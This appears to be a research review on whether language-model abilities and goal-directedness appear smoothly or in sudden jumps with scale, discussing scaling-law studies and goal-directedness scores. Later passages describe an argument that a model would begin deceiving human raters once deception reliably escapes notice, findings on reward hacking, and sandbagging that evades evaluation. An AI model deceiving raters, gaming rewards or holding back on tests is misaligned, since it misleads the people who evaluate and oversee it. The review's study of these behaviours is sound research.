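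That is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis very hard to refute. Any single token's curve is consistent with it, because a token with a sudden curve counts as monogenic and one with a gradual curve counts as polygenic. Even the sudden curves are uncertain evidence, since there was only one training run at each size and a sharp drop could be noise. Michaud and colleagues suggested training several copies at each size and checking whether the mean loss across copies falls smoothly. But even if it does, the individual copies might still split into two clusters, as they did in the addition experiments of Zhao and colleagues. Detecting this would require looking at the distribution of the copies' losses as well as their mean.

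The hypothesis would be easier to test if researchers could identify quanta without using scaling curves. Michaud and colleagues tried to do this with gradients. For a given token, the gradient shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. If a network predicts two tokens using the same internal mechanism, their gradients should be similar. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model already predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped them by the similarity of their gradients. Many of the groups made sense to a human reader, such as one consisting of tokens that continue a numerical sequence.

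If these groups are quanta, their sizes should fall with rank as a power law with a slope of about −1.08. Michaud and colleagues measured a slope of −1.24, with an uncertainty they put at 0.2 or more. They found this encouraging, but the test is weak. That slope implies an α of 0.24, about three times the measured value of 0.08 they were trying to confirm, and the uncertainty alone is more than twice 0.08. The method also treats every token as monogenic, which their own curves suggest is usually wrong.

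### Watching one model learn

The standard example of a sudden change across a single model's training checkpoints is the formation of induction heads, the components that continue a repeated pattern. This change was comparatively easy to spot because induction heads improve predictions on enough tokens to leave a bump in the overall loss curve. They are near the top of the quantization model's list. A mechanism ten thousand places further down could form just as abruptly without visibly changing the loss curve.

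A single network can learn some abilities suddenly and others gradually. The small transformers in *In-Context Algebra* (2025) went through the same sequence of stages in run after run. Their loss dropped sharply when they learned to copy earlier facts. Later abilities, such as working out which symbol acts as the identity element, developed gradually and roughly together, apparently by building on copying.

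The training data can also affect whether a skill improves smoothly or suddenly. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a language model's internal representation of numbers improved smoothly from the start of training on ordinary text. Transformers trained only to add also improved smoothly on nine-digit addition. On three-digit addition, with one common training algorithm, accuracy on unseen sums jumped with one random seed and never rose above chance with another.

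A smooth average can also hide a temporary decline. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) followed a Pythia model with 160 million parameters on a task where it must work out which of two named people is receiving something. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000 of training, the model's loss on a fixed sample of text fell at every checkpoint, from 3.73 to 2.68, while its accuracy on the task dropped below chance and then recovered.

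The largest study of individual tokens is by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They carried out more than 110 training runs, with models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text. They wanted to know whether mean loss follows a power law because each token's loss does, or because the model learns different tokens at different times. To find out, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token:

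ℓ(t) ≈ ℓ_after + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))]

Here σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, Δ is the size of the drop in loss, τ is now the time at which the drop is half complete, and λ is how steep the drop is. The middle 80 percent of the drop lasts about 4.4/λ.

The loss on a typical token stayed on a plateau, dropped over a limited period and then levelled off lower. In runs with different random seeds, the loss on the same token tended to drop at about the same time. When Wang and colleagues lined up the curves by their midpoints, early and late drops had very similar shapes. The midpoints roughly followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and progressively fewer later. By combining this distribution with a single average shape, the researchers could reconstruct how quickly the mean loss fell with training steps, data or model size. They then changed the training mix to favour text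 whose tokens the model was due to learn in a chosen period, and the loss on held-out text fell 11 percent faster.

This is good evidence, from real text and models of a respectable size, that the power law comes mainly from when tokens are learned. It is weaker evidence that each piece of learning is indivisible. An S-shaped curve can be steep or shallow, and fitting only one to each token picks out the largest drop and smooths over any smaller ones. A polygenic token that improved in several modest steps would appear as one broad drop. Wang and colleagues say they use the curve to locate the main learning event and don't claim that tokens follow it exactly.

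### Splitting the loss by direction

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tackle the polygenic problem directly, by dividing up the loss on each token. Training moves a network through a space with one dimension for every parameter. Between two checkpoints, the change in loss on a single example is approximately a sum over perpendicular directions in that space. Each direction contributes

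(slope of the example's loss in that direction) × (distance the network moved in that direction)

plus a correction for curvature. Their method, POLCA, adds up these contributions over the course of training, so that every example has a separate loss curve for each direction. It then groups together examples whose curves have similar shapes. If a token benefits from two skills, and the network learns them by moving in different directions, the token can belong to two groups.

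The researchers tested POLCA on a 9-million-parameter transformer that was learning to add three-digit numbers, which sometimes requires carrying a 1 from the previous column. Grouping output digits by their ordinary loss curves revealed which column a digit was in but not whether it involved a carry. In the group with the highest share of carries, only 51 percent of the digits had one, compared with 97 percent when the researchers used POLCA. They also counted hidden breakthroughs, meaning groups whose loss curves turned downwards most sharply after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off. These made up 35.5 percent of POLCA's groups and none of the groups based on ordinary loss.

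Both comparisons make the method look somewhat better than it is. POLCA forms groups separately for every direction, so it has more chances to produce one that consists almost entirely of carries. This can't be the whole explanation, because one of the first two directions already gave a group that was 90 percent carries. The count of breakthroughs has a more basic weakness. The researchers date a breakthrough to the point where improvement accelerates most, but a gradual curve also has such a point. The 35.5 percent therefore shows that different groups of examples improved at times when the average was flat, but not how abruptly they improved.

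Kangaslahti and colleagues also applied POLCA to a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. It picked out groups with a recognisable grammatical role, such as "to" and "from" following the first clause of a sentence. Some of these groups showed sudden changes in particular directions while their ordinary loss curves stayed smooth. Nobody has yet done this for a large model. The addition experiment needed measurements every 20 training steps and compute-intensive curvature calculations, and developers rarely save checkpoints nearly that often.

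### Skills that build on other skills

The quantization model treats quanta as independent, which is a simplification. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested nine open models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 53 simple tasks and 38 combinations of them. A simple task might be to turn "run" into "running", and a combination might be to do that and then capitalize the result. They recorded when each model first reached a fixed level of accuracy on each task. The order was similar across models (average rank correlation 0.81), and the combined tasks usually came after their parts.

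This supports a common order of learning but provides little evidence about jumps. Liu and colleagues measured when scores on each task crossed a threshold, not how quickly they crossed it. They used checkpoints about 20 billion tokens apart and gave credit only for exact answers, which can make gradual improvement look sudden. The agreement between models also disappeared when they set the threshold as a fraction of each model's own best score.

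*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) extends the theory to skills that depend on one another. The time a network takes to learn a quantum is now proportional to κ/p, where *p* is the share of examples that need the quantum and κ is how hard it is to learn given what the network already knows. Computing x^8, for example, is hard to learn directly but much easier once the network can square a number and apply the operation three times. A network can therefore learn a rare skill before a common one if it already has the skills that the rare one builds on.

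They began with a version of the parity experiment that used 64 separate tasks with different frequencies. The loss on each task fell sharply, generally earlier for the more common tasks. The weighted average fell more gradually, with a transition 22.6 times as broad as the median task's, so a person who saw only the average would have no reason to suspect any sudden drops.

In a second experiment, each of 32 tasks combined two parity problems, one specific to that task and one shared with several others. The answer was "no" only if both parities were 1, and "yes" otherwise. Since "yes" is right three quarters of the time, a network that can compute neither parity has a loss of at least 0.81 bits. If it then learns one of the two, its loss can fall to 0 when that parity is 0, because the answer is always "yes", but only to 1 bit when that parity is 1, because both answers are equally likely.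 These cases are equally common, so the average loss should fall to exactly half a bit and stay there until the network learns the other parity.

This happened on the task that Minniti and colleagues highlight. The network became reliable at the task's own parity at about step 750 and at the shared one at about step 12,550. Between those steps, the loss stayed near half a bit. So a task with two components can improve in two jumps with a long wait between them. With more components and shorter waits, the same process would look gradual. This was one task in one training run, and Minniti and colleagues say that matching the predicted plateau doesn't prove that the network internally computes the answer in those two parts.

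Minniti and colleagues' most informative experiment on discreteness used a less artificial task, training a small transformer on only 300 examples to turn numerals into English words, so that 346 becomes "three hundred forty six". They measured how much each stretch of training helped each prediction, then described the pattern with 13 components, each of which a prediction either used or didn't use. This captured between 45 and 53 percent of the variation, depending on the layer. An ordinary decomposition with the same number of components, but without the on-or-off restriction, captured 75 to 79 percent. Part of the difference arises because the restricted version also excludes negative values, which occur when training makes a prediction worse. But even on a task that follows a short list of rules, describing learning with on-or-off components leaves out a good deal. They have not yet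 tried the method on natural language or large models.

### A claimed transition between capabilities

A sudden change in how two abilities relate to each other would be a different kind of hidden jump. Amin (2026) reports one between reasoning and truthfulness in *Lying Is Just a Phase*. The paper measures reasoning with HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, and truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. "Coupling" is the change in the TruthfulQA score divided by the change in the HellaSwag score from one model size to the next. Amin reports that coupling is negative below a critical size and positive above it, and that this switch is not visible in the loss curve.

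The main evidence is a correlation of −0.989 between HellaSwag and TruthfulQA scores in eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Any two scores that change steadily with size, one up and one down, will have a correlation close to −1. So the correlation shows that the larger Pythia models did better on HellaSwag and worse on TruthfulQA, but not that one change caused the other.

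Nor do the eight models establish a transition. Amin puts the critical size at 3.5 billion parameters, but the correlation covers the whole series, including two models well above that size. If the two scores had started to rise together there, the correlation would probably be weaker. The 95 percent interval for the critical size runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion parameters, which extends beyond the largest Pythia model, so the data are compatible with no reversal at all within the family. And Amin's formula for the coupling is

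γ(N) = γ_0 × log10(N / N_c)

where N_c is the critical size and γ_0 is a constant. On a logarithmic axis, this is a straight line that passes through zero. The sign changes at N_c, but nothing jumps.

Amin also reports sign changes in other model families, at sizes from 0.12 to 7 billion parameters. Some of these families contain very few models. Falcon, for example, has three, which give only two values of the coupling. Earlier researchers found that truthfulness scores can fall and then recover as models grow, so a reversal somewhere is believable. Amin also finds that the correlation becomes positive after dividing both scores by the width of the model. This result deserves little weight because, as Amin acknowledges, dividing two bounded scores by the same growing number can by itself create a positive correlation. The Pythia models do show that loss can follow a smooth curve almost perfectly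 while two test scores move in opposite directions.

### Power laws without quanta

Theories without discrete skills also predict power laws. The best known, which Michaud and colleagues credit to Sharma and Kaplan, treats learning as approximating a smooth function. Suppose the data vary in *d* independent ways, so they lie on a *d*-dimensional surface, or manifold. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) explains that a network with *N* parameters can divide this surface into about *N* patches and fit a flat piece to each. The width of a patch is proportional to N^(−1/d). The error from fitting a flat piece to a curved function is proportional to the square of that width, or N^(−2/d), so a loss that squares the error falls as N^(−4/d). An exponent of 0.083 would correspond to about 48 dimensions. No skill switches on in this account, because a larger network approximates the function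 more finely everywhere.

This may not apply to language. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) objects that text is a sequence of discrete tokens with no apparent manifold, although networks do convert tokens into continuous vectors that might lie near one. Another possible explanation is superposition, the tendency of networks to represent more features than they have neurons. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) obtains power laws from it in toy models.

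The quantization model's own derivation works just as well without discreteness. Suppose that a network improves gradually at every skill, and that the fraction of skill *k* it still lacks, *m*, depends only on k/n, where *n* now measures the network's overall progress. The excess loss is then proportional to

∫ k^−(α+1) m(k/n) dk

Substituting k = nu turns this into n^−α multiplied by an integral that doesn't depend on *n* (provided *m* shrinks quickly enough for the most common skills). The original model is the special case in which *m* jumps from 0 to 1 at k = n. If each skill instead took a hundredfold increase in *n* to learn, the exponent would be the same. The power law comes from the range of frequencies and the order of learning, so it can't be evidence that individual skills are learned suddenly.

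Both pictures may be right about different data. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* models datasets using percolation theory, which studies how random connections join things into clusters. In one regime, the data form many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law, and a network learns them one by one, like quanta. In the other, a single large manifold dominates, and the network learns to approximate a function on it. Both regimes produce power-law scaling. So far, the theory has been tested only on toy datasets.

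Michaud and colleagues shared many of these doubts from the start. They said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also conceded that language models typically seem to improve gradually with scale, so it could be simpler to assume a smooth process than to assume that most tasks draw on many hidden quanta. They thought that settling the question would require studying what is inside networks at different scales.

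## What the two accounts predict for goal-directedness

The scoring-rule explanation and the quantization model can both be true of the same language model, because the first is about how a score transforms behaviour and the second is about what is lost in averaging.

The two accounts can both hold. Suppose a model learns each of 1,000 small skills suddenly, at a different size, so that the share it has learned, *p*, rises smoothly. If every test question needs a random ten of those skills, the model passes about p^10 of the questions, which is 11 percent when it has 80 percent of the skills and 35 percent when it has 90 percent. A ten-token answer gives the same figures if accuracy on each token rises smoothly through the same values. GPT-3's accuracy falls roughly geometrically as answers get longer, and this fits sudden skills as well as gradual ones.

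Testing the model repeatedly on the same questions could distinguish these cases. If it gets each of ten steps right 80 percent of the time, it should pass any given question on about 11 percent of attempts. If it has fully learned 80 percent of the skills and none of the others, it should pass about 11 percent of the questions every time and never pass the rest.

The two accounts conflict only over whether a single ability, measured by itself, improves smoothly. The answer can depend on which quantity is measured. Michaud and colleagues used parity problems to demonstrate quanta, but Windows on Theory describes an earlier parity-learning experiment in which the error and loss dropped abruptly while the weights on the relevant inputs grew more gradually.

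### Three hypotheses about goals

Applying either account to goals is an inference. The prediction depends on how a model produces goal-directed behaviour, which it could do in at least three ways.

Goal-directedness might be a single quantum, the hypothesis closest to goal realism. It might instead need several components at once. For example, an agent repairing a program has to remember the request, keep track of what it has tried, plan, carry out each step and recover from errors, and failing at any of these can ruin the attempt. Or, as goal reductionists would expect, it might be a sum of many small tendencies, such as checking results in one kind of situation and persisting after a setback in another.

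| Hypothesis | Average training loss | Partial-credit score | All-or-nothing score | Curves for separate parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quantum | Smooth, perhaps with a small bump | Jumps | Jumps at the same scale | Everything that uses the mechanism jumps together |
| Several components at once | Smooth | Rises as each component improves | Stays low, then climbs late | Each component has its own curve, and the weakest holds back the whole |
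| Sum of small tendencies | Smooth | Rises gradually | Rises gradually if each situation counts separately, late and steeply if the model must pass them all | Many small changes, spread over a wide range of scale |

Loss doesn't help distinguish these three hypotheses, because it would probably look smooth under all of them. An all-or-nothing score helps little, because it can look abrupt under any of them. A jump in partial credit suggests a single quantum, although several components arriving together would also cause a jump.

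Disabling one part of the system would help to separate the last two hypotheses. If a task needs every component, losing one should ruin nearly every attempt, whereas if goal-directedness is a sum of small tendencies, losing one should lower the score only slightly. Real systems may combine the two, since each tendency could need several components.

### Five components at five model sizes

Consider a task with five components and a series of five models. In case A, all the components become more reliable together. In case B, a component works either always or never, and each model has one more working component than the model before it. If the components fail independently of one another, the scores are:

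| Model size | Mean component score, A and B | Reliability of each component, A | Working components, B | All-or-nothing score, A | All-or-nothing score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 of 5 | 0.0003 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 of 5 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3 of 5 | 0.078 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4 of 5 | 0.328 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5 of 5 | 1 | 1 |

The mean component score is the same in both cases, although every component improves gradually in A and jumps in B. The all-or-nothing score rises late in both. At the fourth size it is 0.328 in A and 0 in B, and twenty attempts would normally be enough to tell these apart. But this difference shows which case applies only if every task needs all five components and failures are independent.

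Suppose instead that some tasks are easier. If 0.03 percent of all tasks need only the component that arrives first, 1 percent need at most the first two, 7.8 percent at most the first three and 32.8 percent at most the first four, then case B produces the same all-or-nothing scores as case A. Case A can also produce the same scores as case B if exactly one component fails on every attempt at the fourth size, exactly two at the third, and so on. That pattern of failures is contrived, but tests that mix easy and hard tasks are normal. We therefore can't tell from either aggregate score alone which case holds.

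The component curves can distinguish case A from case B. In case A, five similar curves rise together, while in case B each component has a step at a different model size. Five model sizes are still too few to show how sudden each step is.

Evaluators can also replace a component and measure how success changes. They might give the fourth model an external record of everything it has tried, so that it never loses track. In case A, success would rise from 0.33 to 0.41, which is 0.8^4. In case B, it would rise from 0 to 1 if tracking was the missing component, and otherwise stay at 0. This matters for safety testing because a model that fails every attempt may succeed at all of them once it is given a single software tool.

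Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, found a real example of a late component. They trained image generators on simple objects that varied in shape, colour and size, but never showed them a small blue triangle. Throughout training, they asked for one and used a separate classifier to judge each property. A score that added up the three properties improved fairly smoothly, while a score that multiplied them stayed low and then rose suddenly. The separate curves for each property showed that this happened because the model couldn't reliably change an object's colour until the final stage of training. Okawa and colleagues describe the additive score as "deceptively suggesting smooth progress".

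They illustrate the effect with a simple model in which a network needs *n* abilities and has a fixed chance *q* of learning each missing one at any step. If it never forgets an ability, the chance that it has all of them by step *t* is

(1 − (1 − q)^t)^n

With *q* at 0.01, this chance reaches one half at about step 69 for one ability, step 203 for five and step 269 for ten. The formula has the same form as p^L, but the probability is over training runs instead of attempts, and within any one run each ability switches on all at once.

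In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), Arora and Goyal calculate that a model that is reasonably good at individual skills needs ten times the scale to be as good at pairs of skills, and another tenfold increase for groups of four. Extending this rule, a model would need about 200 times the scale to be as good at combining five components as it is at each one. This is only a rough guide, since the theory concerns questions about text, not the pursuit of goals over many steps.

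Some evidence suggests that curves for simpler tasks can help forecast those for more complex ones. Liu and colleagues, who compared simple tasks with combinations of them, also tried to predict each combined task's accuracy curve from the curves of tasks with similar internal representations. The predictions explained 68 to 84 percent of the variation on average, depending on the model. However, they left out tasks whose scores barely changed, most of which were combinations that stayed at zero throughout. For a dangerous ability, a forecast would be most valuable in those cases.

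### When one skill waits for another

Components may also depend on one another. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a "domino effect" in which some skills start to improve only after others have finished improving.

In one experiment, a small network learned three parity problems at once. The first used two bits of the input, the second used another two, and the third used all four. Parities over more bits are much harder to learn from scratch, but a network that can solve the first two problems only has to combine their answers to solve the third. Progress on the third problem began just after the network had mastered the other two. This might have happened because the third problem was harder, so the researchers replaced it with a parity over four unrelated bits. The network took much longer to learn this new problem, which suggests that it had been reusing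 the first two answers to solve the original one.

They summarise the process in an equation. If u_i is the part of skill *i* that the network still lacks, then

du_i/dt = −η B_i p_i u_i / (Σ_j p_j u_j + N_0)

where p_i is how often training examples use the skill, η sets the overall speed of learning and N_0 represents wasted effort. The denominator makes unlearned skills compete for a limited amount of change in the network. B_i represents dependency, and the researchers choose it so that a skill makes little progress without its prerequisites. In one simulation, they arranged three skills in a chain and made the first skill the rarest and the last the most common. The network still learned them in the order of the chain.

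A natural inference is that goal-directed behaviour could develop in this way. If four of the five components depended on the fifth, keeping track of the situation, those four would stay weak until tracking became reliable and then improve together. The partial-credit score would jump, and the all-or-nothing score would jump with it or soon after. On either score, this would look just like the arrival of a single quantum. Only a separate curve for tracking, which would rise before the others, would show the difference.

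The strength of the domino effect depends on the training algorithm. In a simplified model with two unrelated skills, the time plain gradient descent needed to learn the rarer skill grew roughly in proportion to its rarity. Under an algorithm that uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient, the common skill determined almost every update until the network had learned it, and the network learned the rarer skill after a constant delay. Adam, a common algorithm for training language models, fell in between. With many skills, or with less unequal frequencies, the curves overlapped and looked smoother. These results track learning over training time in small networks and simulations, so they don't establish that dependencies cause steps across model sizes.

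A network may also learn a task without first learning the parts an evaluator would divide it into. Minniti and colleagues varied how often their parity network saw combined tasks compared with the simpler tasks they built on. The network learned the simpler tasks first when the combined tasks were 1.1 times as common, but when they were five times as common, it learned most of the combined tasks first, apparently by a direct shortcut. An agent might likewise succeed at a goal while failing an evaluator's separate test of planning, so evaluators need to check component curves against performance on the whole task.

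### Goals learned after pre-training

The quantization model was built for pre-training, in which an AI model learns to predict text. In its basic form, the order of learning depends on how often each skill is useful. Developers teach much of an agent's behaviour later, through reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks and training makes the actions that earned a reward more likely. These tasks are often quite different from the pre-training text, so how often a skill helps to predict text is a poor guide to when reinforcement learning will produce it.

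When the reward depends only on the final outcome, an agent can learn only if it sometimes succeeds. In the example with five components, an agent whose components each work 20 percent of the time succeeds about once in 3,100 attempts, compared with about once in three at 80 percent. *h1* (2025) analyses a simplified model in which the success rate on a long task is the product of the success rates on its steps. In this model, training directly on the full task gives almost no signal when nearly every attempt fails. Starting with short tasks and gradually lengthening them reduces the number of attempts needed by a factor that grows exponentially with the task's length.

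In the dispute over emergent abilities, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the outputs of finished GPT-3 models, so their choice of score couldn't change what those models had learned. In reinforcement learning with an outcome-only reward, the all-or-nothing score is the training signal, so it affects what the agent learns. While the score is near zero, the agent learns very little. Once successes become more frequent, each round of training has more to reinforce, which produces further successes. This feedback should produce a steep curve, which would reflect a real change in behaviour even though the scoring rule helped to cause it.

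In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) observed a jump of this kind. They trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to write programs for puzzles based on Manufactoria, a game about building factories that sort robots. They invented new puzzles and a new programming notation, so the model couldn't have seen the solutions before. At first it solved none of the puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. Training with a pass-or-fail reward brought no improvement because there were no successes to reinforce. Rewarding the fraction of test cases passed helped for about 100 steps, but progress then levelled off with fewer than 0.01 percent of programs passing every test.

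The researchers then started training with partial credit before switching to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1 percent of programs passed every test. The pass rate then rose sharply, and the trained model eventually solved nearly all of the puzzles in the family. Partial credit helped get training started, but no one could have told from the levelled-off partial-credit score that the model was close to finding full solutions.

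Whether reinforcement learning produces jumps also depends on the mix of training tasks. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analyse a small transformer that can already carry out a single step perfectly and must learn to chain steps together, with a reward only for the right final answer. If the training tasks come in many lengths, each a modest multiple of the one before, progress on shorter tasks makes slightly longer ones learnable and performance rises steadily. If the gaps between lengths are large, performance stalls for long periods and then jumps. When they trained models to multiply numbers, a full range of lengths similarly produced steady progress, while a few widely spaced lengths left the models stuck on longer problems for a long time, sometimes permanently.

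Their setup suggests a way to combine theories of the two stages, although nobody has shown that real agents learn like this. Pre-training might supply the components, at times that depend on how often the training text uses them, and reinforcement learning might then teach the agent to put them together. In that case, two agents of the same size could have very different curves if their developers chose different training tasks. A jump from one released agent to the next would be weak evidence about the effect of scale unless the developers had kept the reinforcement learning the same.

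### A threshold at which deception pays

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt applied ideas about emergence to goals in his essay *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (2023), published shortly before the quantization model and the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues. Steinhardt uses "optimization" to mean choosing from a wide range of actions according to their long-term consequences, which is close to goal-directedness.

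Steinhardt's essay relies on two principles. An ability that would lower training loss will probably emerge eventually, even if current models show little of it. And as models grow and train on more and better data, complex heuristics tend to replace simple ones. Planning fits both. People usually write with some plan in mind, and many texts are about people with plans, so a model that can represent plans should predict text better. Planning is also complex, and it succeeds only if several steps go right, which corresponds to the hypothesis that goal-directedness needs several components at once. But the principles don't predict when an ability will emerge, and Steinhardt notes that the loss could stop falling before a particular ability does, or that other abilities could account for the improvement.

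The essay's argument about deception describes a different route to a jump. Suppose that human raters score a model's answers from 1 to 7. A good honest answer gets 6, a deceptive answer that escapes notice gets 6.5, and one that the rater catches gets 1. If deception escapes notice with probability *d*, it earns more on average when

6.5d + 1(1 − d) > 6

which means that *d* must be above 10/11, or about 91 percent. A model that always took the better-paying option would never deceive while its chance of success was 90 percent and would always deceive once that chance reached 92 percent.

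Here the behaviour jumps even though the ability to deceive improves smoothly. The model starts acting differently, so the jump isn't a metric artifact, and it doesn't require a new quantum. Steinhardt expects the change to be less abrupt in practice, because deception is easier in some situations and would cross the threshold there first. The amount of deception could still grow much faster than the underlying ability.

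The calculation gives the point at which deception would increase a model's reward, but a model that never attempts a deceptive answer never receives the extra half point, so training can't reinforce deception. Similarly, Sun and colleagues' model learned nothing from pass-or-fail rewards while every program failed. Deception could therefore appear well after that point. It could also appear earlier if the model had picked it up from human text or generalised it from milder habits such as flattery.

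Steinhardt cites evidence of both smooth and sudden change in reward hacking. Pan and colleagues found a sudden change with larger models, but also with longer training and finer control over actions. Gao and colleagues found that over-optimisation of a learned reward followed smooth scaling laws, whether it came from more reinforcement learning or from choosing the best of more candidate answers.

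## Scores for how fully a system pursues a given goal

A model can miss a goal because it lacks the ability to reach it, or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Success rates mix these two causes, and both can change with scale. Two formal scores are meant to separate goal-directedness from success. Capability-conditioned goal-directedness (GD) is the share of a model's abilities that it uses. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how well a goal predicts what a system does. As with exact-match scoring, the formula for either score can flatten a jump in behaviour or produce a jump in the score.

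### GD and the block-building tests

Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from Google DeepMind, introduced GD in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They defined it as

GD = (achieved return − random return) / (full-use return − random return)

A return is the number of points an outcome earns. The achieved return is the model's average return, the random return is what it would get by acting at random, and the full-use return is what it would get by using all its abilities. A model that does no better than chance scores 0, and one that gets everything its abilities allow scores 1, however limited those abilities are.

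The researchers tested models in a text-based world of three to five blocks. In the Information Gathering task, the model must build the highest possible tower from two of the blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but the readings are noisy. In the Cognitive Effort task, the model is given the heights and must say how to divide all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible. Plan and Execute also requires it to build the towers, and the Combined Task requires it to measure the blocks first.

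One Cognitive Effort run used blocks of 9.35, 7.91 and 6.39 cm. Three blocks can be divided into two towers in three ways, and the single block is always the lower tower. A random choice gives a lower tower of 7.88 cm on average, and the best choice gives one of 9.35 cm. A model that could find the best division but chose the second best would score (7.91 − 7.88) / (9.35 − 7.88), or about 0.02. With so few outcomes, one attempt provides very little evidence, so only averages over many runs are useful.

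The full-use return is the hardest of the three to measure. The researchers tested each model separately on the parts of a task, such as estimating one block's height, listing possible divisions, evaluating them, selecting the best and building it. They then combined the results in a simulation. For the Combined Task, each round of the simulation goes as follows:

1. Take a set of blocks and add to each height an error drawn from the model's own height estimates.
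2. Draw the number of divisions the model managed to list, and pick that many at random.
3. Add an evaluation error to each division and choose the one that then looks best.
4. Alter that choice by the kinds of mistake the model made when selecting and building.

The average height of the lower tower over many rounds estimates what the model would achieve if it did every part of the task as well as it did that part alone.

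No model reached full goal-directedness (GD) on Information Gathering or the Combined Task. Models measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a suboptimal tower from the single readings. GD also differed from task success. On Plan and Execute, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes but had very high GD, because they built towers as well within the full task as they did in isolation. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building in isolation but did no better than the others on the full task, so their GD was lower.

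A long conversation can make a model less accurate, which would look like a lack of effort. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so conversation length wasn't the main cause of their shortfall. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on Information Gathering, but they remained far below the full-use estimate.

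The models came in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some evidence that GD measures a property of the model and not just of one test. But these models date from spring 2025 or earlier and, as of December 2026, are well behind the best available. Even in 2025 the tests left little room for improvement. *GDM paper*, a short commentary by Thomas Kwa, put Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95 percent and GPT-4 above 70 percent. Kwa had hoped that GD could help forecast when models become capable of scheming, but with scores this close to the ceiling, evaluators can't tell whether later models are more goal-directed. To find out, they would need tasks on which current models still leave much of their ability unused.

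### How a ratio hides and invents jumps

Suppose that random play earns 15, full use of a model's abilities would earn 16, and the model earns 15.5. Its GD is 0.5. If the figures for the next model in the series are 15, 20 and 17.5, its GD is also 0.5. The GD curve is flat, as it should be, because each model achieves half of the gain over random play that its abilities allow. But the gain achieved has grown from 0.5 to 2.5, which is a large improvement in the towers, so a flat GD curve is no reassurance about what a model can bring about.

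The same division can also produce a false jump. If sampling error adds 0.2 to the achieved return, the first model's GD rises from 0.5 to 0.7, while the second's rises only to 0.54. Underestimating the full-use return by 0.2 has a similar effect, raising the first model's GD to 0.63 and the second's to 0.52. The gap between full use and random play tends to be smallest for weak models, so random errors are most likely to look like jumps at the lower end of a scaling curve. Everitt and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling all three returns and recomputing the ratio, so the intervals reflect this instability.

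GD has an advantage over an all-or-nothing score. In the earlier example of a task whose five components improve together, the success rate climbs late, and so would a full-use estimate built from separate tests of the components. If the model always uses its abilities fully, the two are equal at every size, so GD stays at 1 and its curve shows no late climb. At the smallest size, though, successes are so rare that measuring the ratio would take tens of thousands of trials.

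Kwa points out that the cancellation also requires tasks that divide cleanly into subtasks whose results predict performance on the whole. If a model doesn't know how to fit the parts together, its poor planning will lower its GD score just as a lack of effort would. Everitt and colleagues found from the transcripts that models nearly always had the right idea, although on three of the four tasks the models needed a hint that their first guess might not be the best. The researchers dropped models that failed to understand a task. That makes sense when comparing finished models, but on a scaling curve it would remove the small models whose scores are needed to show where goal-directedness begins.

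A further assumption is that models make a full effort on the subtasks. A model that used half its ability on everything would appear to have only half the ability, and its GD could still be 1. If a larger version made a full effort on both the whole task and its parts, its results would jump while its GD stayed the same. Kwa suggests using unexpectedly low GD as a warning of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), but this would catch only a model that held back more on the whole task than on the parts.

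GD also covers only the goal in the prompt, so it can miss other things that draw a model's behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes a test in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had to find its way across a grid. When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the model still reached the goal in 98.9 percent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 percent of them, and 75 percent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A score for reaching the goal would barely reflect this attraction, so a sudden increase in the attraction from one model to the next could go unnoticed. Looking for unstated goals requires other methods, such as testing whether a model's preferences are consistent.

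Many of the model's suboptimal moves may have come from a mistaken picture of the grid rather than a lack of effort. On average, 57.9 percent of them would have been optimal on a map of the grid that the researchers decoded from the model's internal representations.

### MEG and the intentional stance

MEG's idea of a goal comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways to predict what a system will do. In the physical stance, an observer uses the system's physical makeup and the laws of physics. In the design stance, the observer assumes that the system will work as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that if the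 intentional stance reliably predicts a great deal of a system's behaviour, the system really does have beliefs and desires.

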